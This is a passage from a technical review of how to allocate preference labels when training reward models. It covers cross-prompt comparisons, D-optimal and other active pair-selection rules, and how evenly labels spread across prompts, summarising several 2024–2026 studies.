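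Two experiments from outside preference learning fixed the total number of labels or samples, and their results conflict. *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) trained search models on a fixed number of labels marking a passage as relevant. One label on every query gave better top results than two, three or four labels on proportionally fewer queries. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) trained models to predict how long a response to a prompt will be. With the total fixed at 7,473 observations, repeated samples from fewer prompts matched or beat one sample from every prompt. Response lengths vary widely even for one prompt, so a single sample is a poor guide to the typical length. But the two sampling plans used different prediction methods, so this is weaker evidence for taking more samples per prompt than the search experiment is for labelling more queries.

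### Comparing responses to different prompts

The two responses in a pair can answer different prompts. A judge could decide, for example, whether a response about raspberries answers its prompt better than a response about tax law answers its own. These cross-prompt comparisons connect parts of the comparison graph that are separate in ordinary preference data.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives a theoretical argument for comparing responses to different prompts. The argument assumes that judges are more likely to choose correctly when the difference in quality is larger. Two responses that one model writes to the same prompt tend to be similar in quality. Responses to different prompts differ more on average, because a model also handles some prompts better than others. Under the paper's assumptions, cross-prompt labels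 are therefore more accurate. In one of its examples, judges label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly. If quality varied as much between prompts as within them, the paper's formula would give 72.5% for cross-prompt pairs.

The experiments used 40,000 labels in each condition, six base models, and prompts from the helpful and harmless parts of HH. For each test prompt, the trained reward model scored 500 responses, and a separate "golden" reward model measured the quality of the top-scoring one. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs did substantially better overall.

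To find out why, Sun and colleagues generated ten responses per prompt and built two artificial datasets. One paired the two middle-ranked responses, which were nearly equal in quality, and the other paired the best with the worst. With the similar pairs, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped a lot. With the dissimilar pairs, cross-prompt comparisons lost most of their advantage but did no clear harm. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had score gaps about as small as those of the similar pairs, so the problem may be common in practice.

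The labels in all these experiments came from the golden reward model, with simulated errors, rather than from people. This matters more here than in most simulations because, if the golden model was trained on same-prompt pairs, its cross-prompt labels partly reflect the arbitrary constants that such training leaves in each prompt's scores. The trained model may easily learn to imitate these constants, but a person comparing an answer about raspberries with one about tax law doesn't know them, and might choose quite differently or find the question meaningless. Some of the information in each cross-prompt label is also about which prompts get better answers, which doesn't help in choosing between two responses to the same prompt.

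### Letting a model choose the pairs

Active selection uses a partly trained model to choose which pairs to label. It can reduce concentration by skipping pairs whose labels the model can already predict, or create it by repeatedly choosing pairs from the same group of difficult prompts.

The simplest rule for choosing pairs to label is to pick those where the model's predicted preference is closest to 50–50. If the rule scores each pair separately, it can choose many pairs from the same prompt. For example, a prompt with ten similar responses has 45 pairs, all of which may be near 50–50, and the rule could select all of them in a single batch.

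Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested a rule that considers the batch as a whole. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two responses' features in pair $i$, and $p_i$ the model's probability that the first response wins. The information in a batch is

$$\mathcal{I} = \sum_i p_i(1 - p_i)\, d_i d_i^{\top}$$

A D-optimal rule picks the batch that maximises the determinant of the information matrix. Suppose there are two features, the responses in each pair differ in only one of them, and all pairs are equally uncertain. The determinant is then proportional to the product of the number of pairs for each feature. With ten labels, that product is 25 for an even split and 9 for a nine-to-one split, so the rule favours spreading labels across features over repeating the same comparison.

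With simulated labels on HH prompts, D-optimal selection gave better and more stable reward models than the six other kinds of rule tested. Allowing cross-prompt pairs made every rule more efficient, but the same three researchers ran both sets of experiments, so this is not independent confirmation. In a two-dimensional illustration, D-optimal selection often compared many points with a single "anchor". In preference data, this form of concentration would mean that one response appears in many pairs, and repeated text brings a risk of overfitting.

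Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, aim for something different, getting the order of every pair in a fixed collection right. Their practical rule keeps an uncertainty range for each pair's score difference and selects the pair with the largest value of

$$\text{half-width of the range} - |\text{estimated score difference}|$$

A pair whose order is already clear gets no more labels, even if the size of the difference is still uncertain.

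Zhao and Jun illustrate the saving with $d$ unrelated pairs, all with a score difference of 1 except one, which has a small difference $\epsilon$. A standard rule that reduces uncertainty equally everywhere needs on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ labels, while theirs needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.05$, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is 40,000 labels against 500. But about 400 of the 500 go to the pair with the small difference. This is efficient for their goal but a poor use of money for a developer who cares about new prompts. A score difference of 0.05 means that people prefer the better response only 51% of the time, so it hardly matters which one the reward model ranks first. A limit on labels per pair would prevent so many from going to one pair.

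Prompt concentration can't arise if the method picks exactly one pair for every prompt. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, picked pairs this way from the responses of 30 language models, using an AI judge. Their best rules choose pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. Reward models and language models trained on the resulting datasets matched or beat those trained on datasets from fixed rules, with as little as a sixth of the labelled data.

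Even so, a few authors can write most of the responses. One of the fixed rules in that comparison always prefers a large Qwen model's response to a small one's, so two models write the entire dataset. Melikidze and colleagues found that this rule worked well only for training language models with DPO, probably because a reward model can fit such data by identifying which model wrote each response, while the language model still benefits from the large model's good answers.

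The evidence on active selection is mixed for language models trained directly on preferences. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) fix the number of labels but let the number of generated responses grow, then allocate the labels across all possible pairs to make the final language model as good as possible. Their method beat common selection rules on film reviews and HH. It optimises across all prompts at once, and its objective doesn't stop a few prompts from receiving many of the labels.

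Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no such advantage when the model being trained generated the candidates itself. Their active rule first picked the prompts on which the model's responses were most unpredictable, then the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. It won no more often than random selection with the same number of labels, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did protect one small model, Gemma-2B, from occasional collapses in general ability. The candidates may explain the difference from ActiveUltraFeedback, since 30 models of varying quality offer more to choose from than repeated samples from one. If every prompt has the same number of candidates, random selection also spreads the labels evenly across prompts on average, without extra work. Win rates don't measure this advantage.
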